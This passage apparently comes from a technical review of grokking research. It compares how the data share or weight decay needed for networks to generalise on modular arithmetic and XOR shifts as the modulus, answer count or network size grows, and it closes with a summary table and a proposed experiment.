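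The fixed width may explain some of the conflict. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that wider networks need less training data to learn modular addition. A network of constant width becomes smaller relative to the task as $p$ grows, which could push the required share back up. Short training might also explain some of it. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that in the kernel regime, where a network's internal features barely change during training, learning modular addition takes a constant share of all pairs. If the networks with large $p$ trained too briefly to leave that regime, they would need a constant share too. Training wider networks for longer at the largest primes would test both explanations.

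Ootani found the opposite trend when only the number of possible answers increased. The networks computed $(a\cdot b+c)\bmod M$ for digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, so there were 1,000 possible inputs for every $M$. When the training set contained 60% of them, all ten seeds grokked for every $M$ up to 8, but only half did at $M=9$ and 30% at $M=10$. More answers required more data here, but in ordinary modular addition a larger modulus increases the number of both inputs and answers, and the two effects may partly cancel.

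Verma instead enlarged the network while keeping $p$ at 97. Half the runs grokked at a weight decay of 0.0077 for the model with 0.82 million weights and 0.0128 for the model with 19 million. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear shift. At a weight decay of 1, the small model grokked reliably, but in a model with 85 million weights, all the attention heads ended up with identical patterns. Enlarging a network can therefore introduce a new regime rather than sharpen an existing boundary. Verma calls this scaling test underpowered because the sweep with all three sizes had only three values of weight decay. Comparing the slopes of the fitted curves as well as their midpoints would show whether the boundary narrows.

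Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, also enlarged the network, but measured an exponent that can only be found by comparing networks of different sizes. Wang trained networks with between 81 and 2,001 weights on XOR, the task of deciding whether two bits differ. At each training step, large gradients (the values used to update each weight) spilled over to neighbouring weights on an artificial graph, sometimes setting off a chain of further spills. The size of the largest chain grew as $N^D$, where $N$ is the number of weights. $D$ was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards. From the smallest network to the largest, these exponents correspond to an 18-fold increase in chain size before learning and a 47-fold increase after.

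The change in $D$ is well outside the reported error of 0.02, and random gradients gave a $D$ of 0.99. But XOR has only four possible inputs and Wang trained on all of them, so the experiment couldn't test generalisation. Wang does cite a companion study that found the same change in a transformer learning modular addition. The change also occurs over training time, not between training conditions. And since $D$ is the slope of a line fitted through several network sizes, it can't be used to assign a phase to a single network in a sweep.

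| Study | What grows | Control parameter | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | modulus | share of pairs used for training | boundary stays near 0.4 and sharpens |
| *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* | modulus | share of pairs used for training | required share falls |
| Ootani | number of possible answers | share of inputs used for training | required share rises |
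| Verma | number of weights | weight decay | no clear shift |
| Rubin and colleagues | width and task size, with noise rescaled | noise | first-order transition among neurons |
| Wang | number of weights | none (training time varies) | scaling exponent rises during learning |

These notions of size answer different questions, and none is the only correct one. Enlarging the modulus tests whether a boundary sharpens as the task grows, and enlarging the network tests whether it survives extra capacity. A boundary could pass one test and fail the other. An experiment that enlarges both, trains enough at every size, and includes a histogram of neurons as well as seeds would show whether the boundary Bi and colleagues found near 0.4 is a property of modular addition or of a network of width 128.
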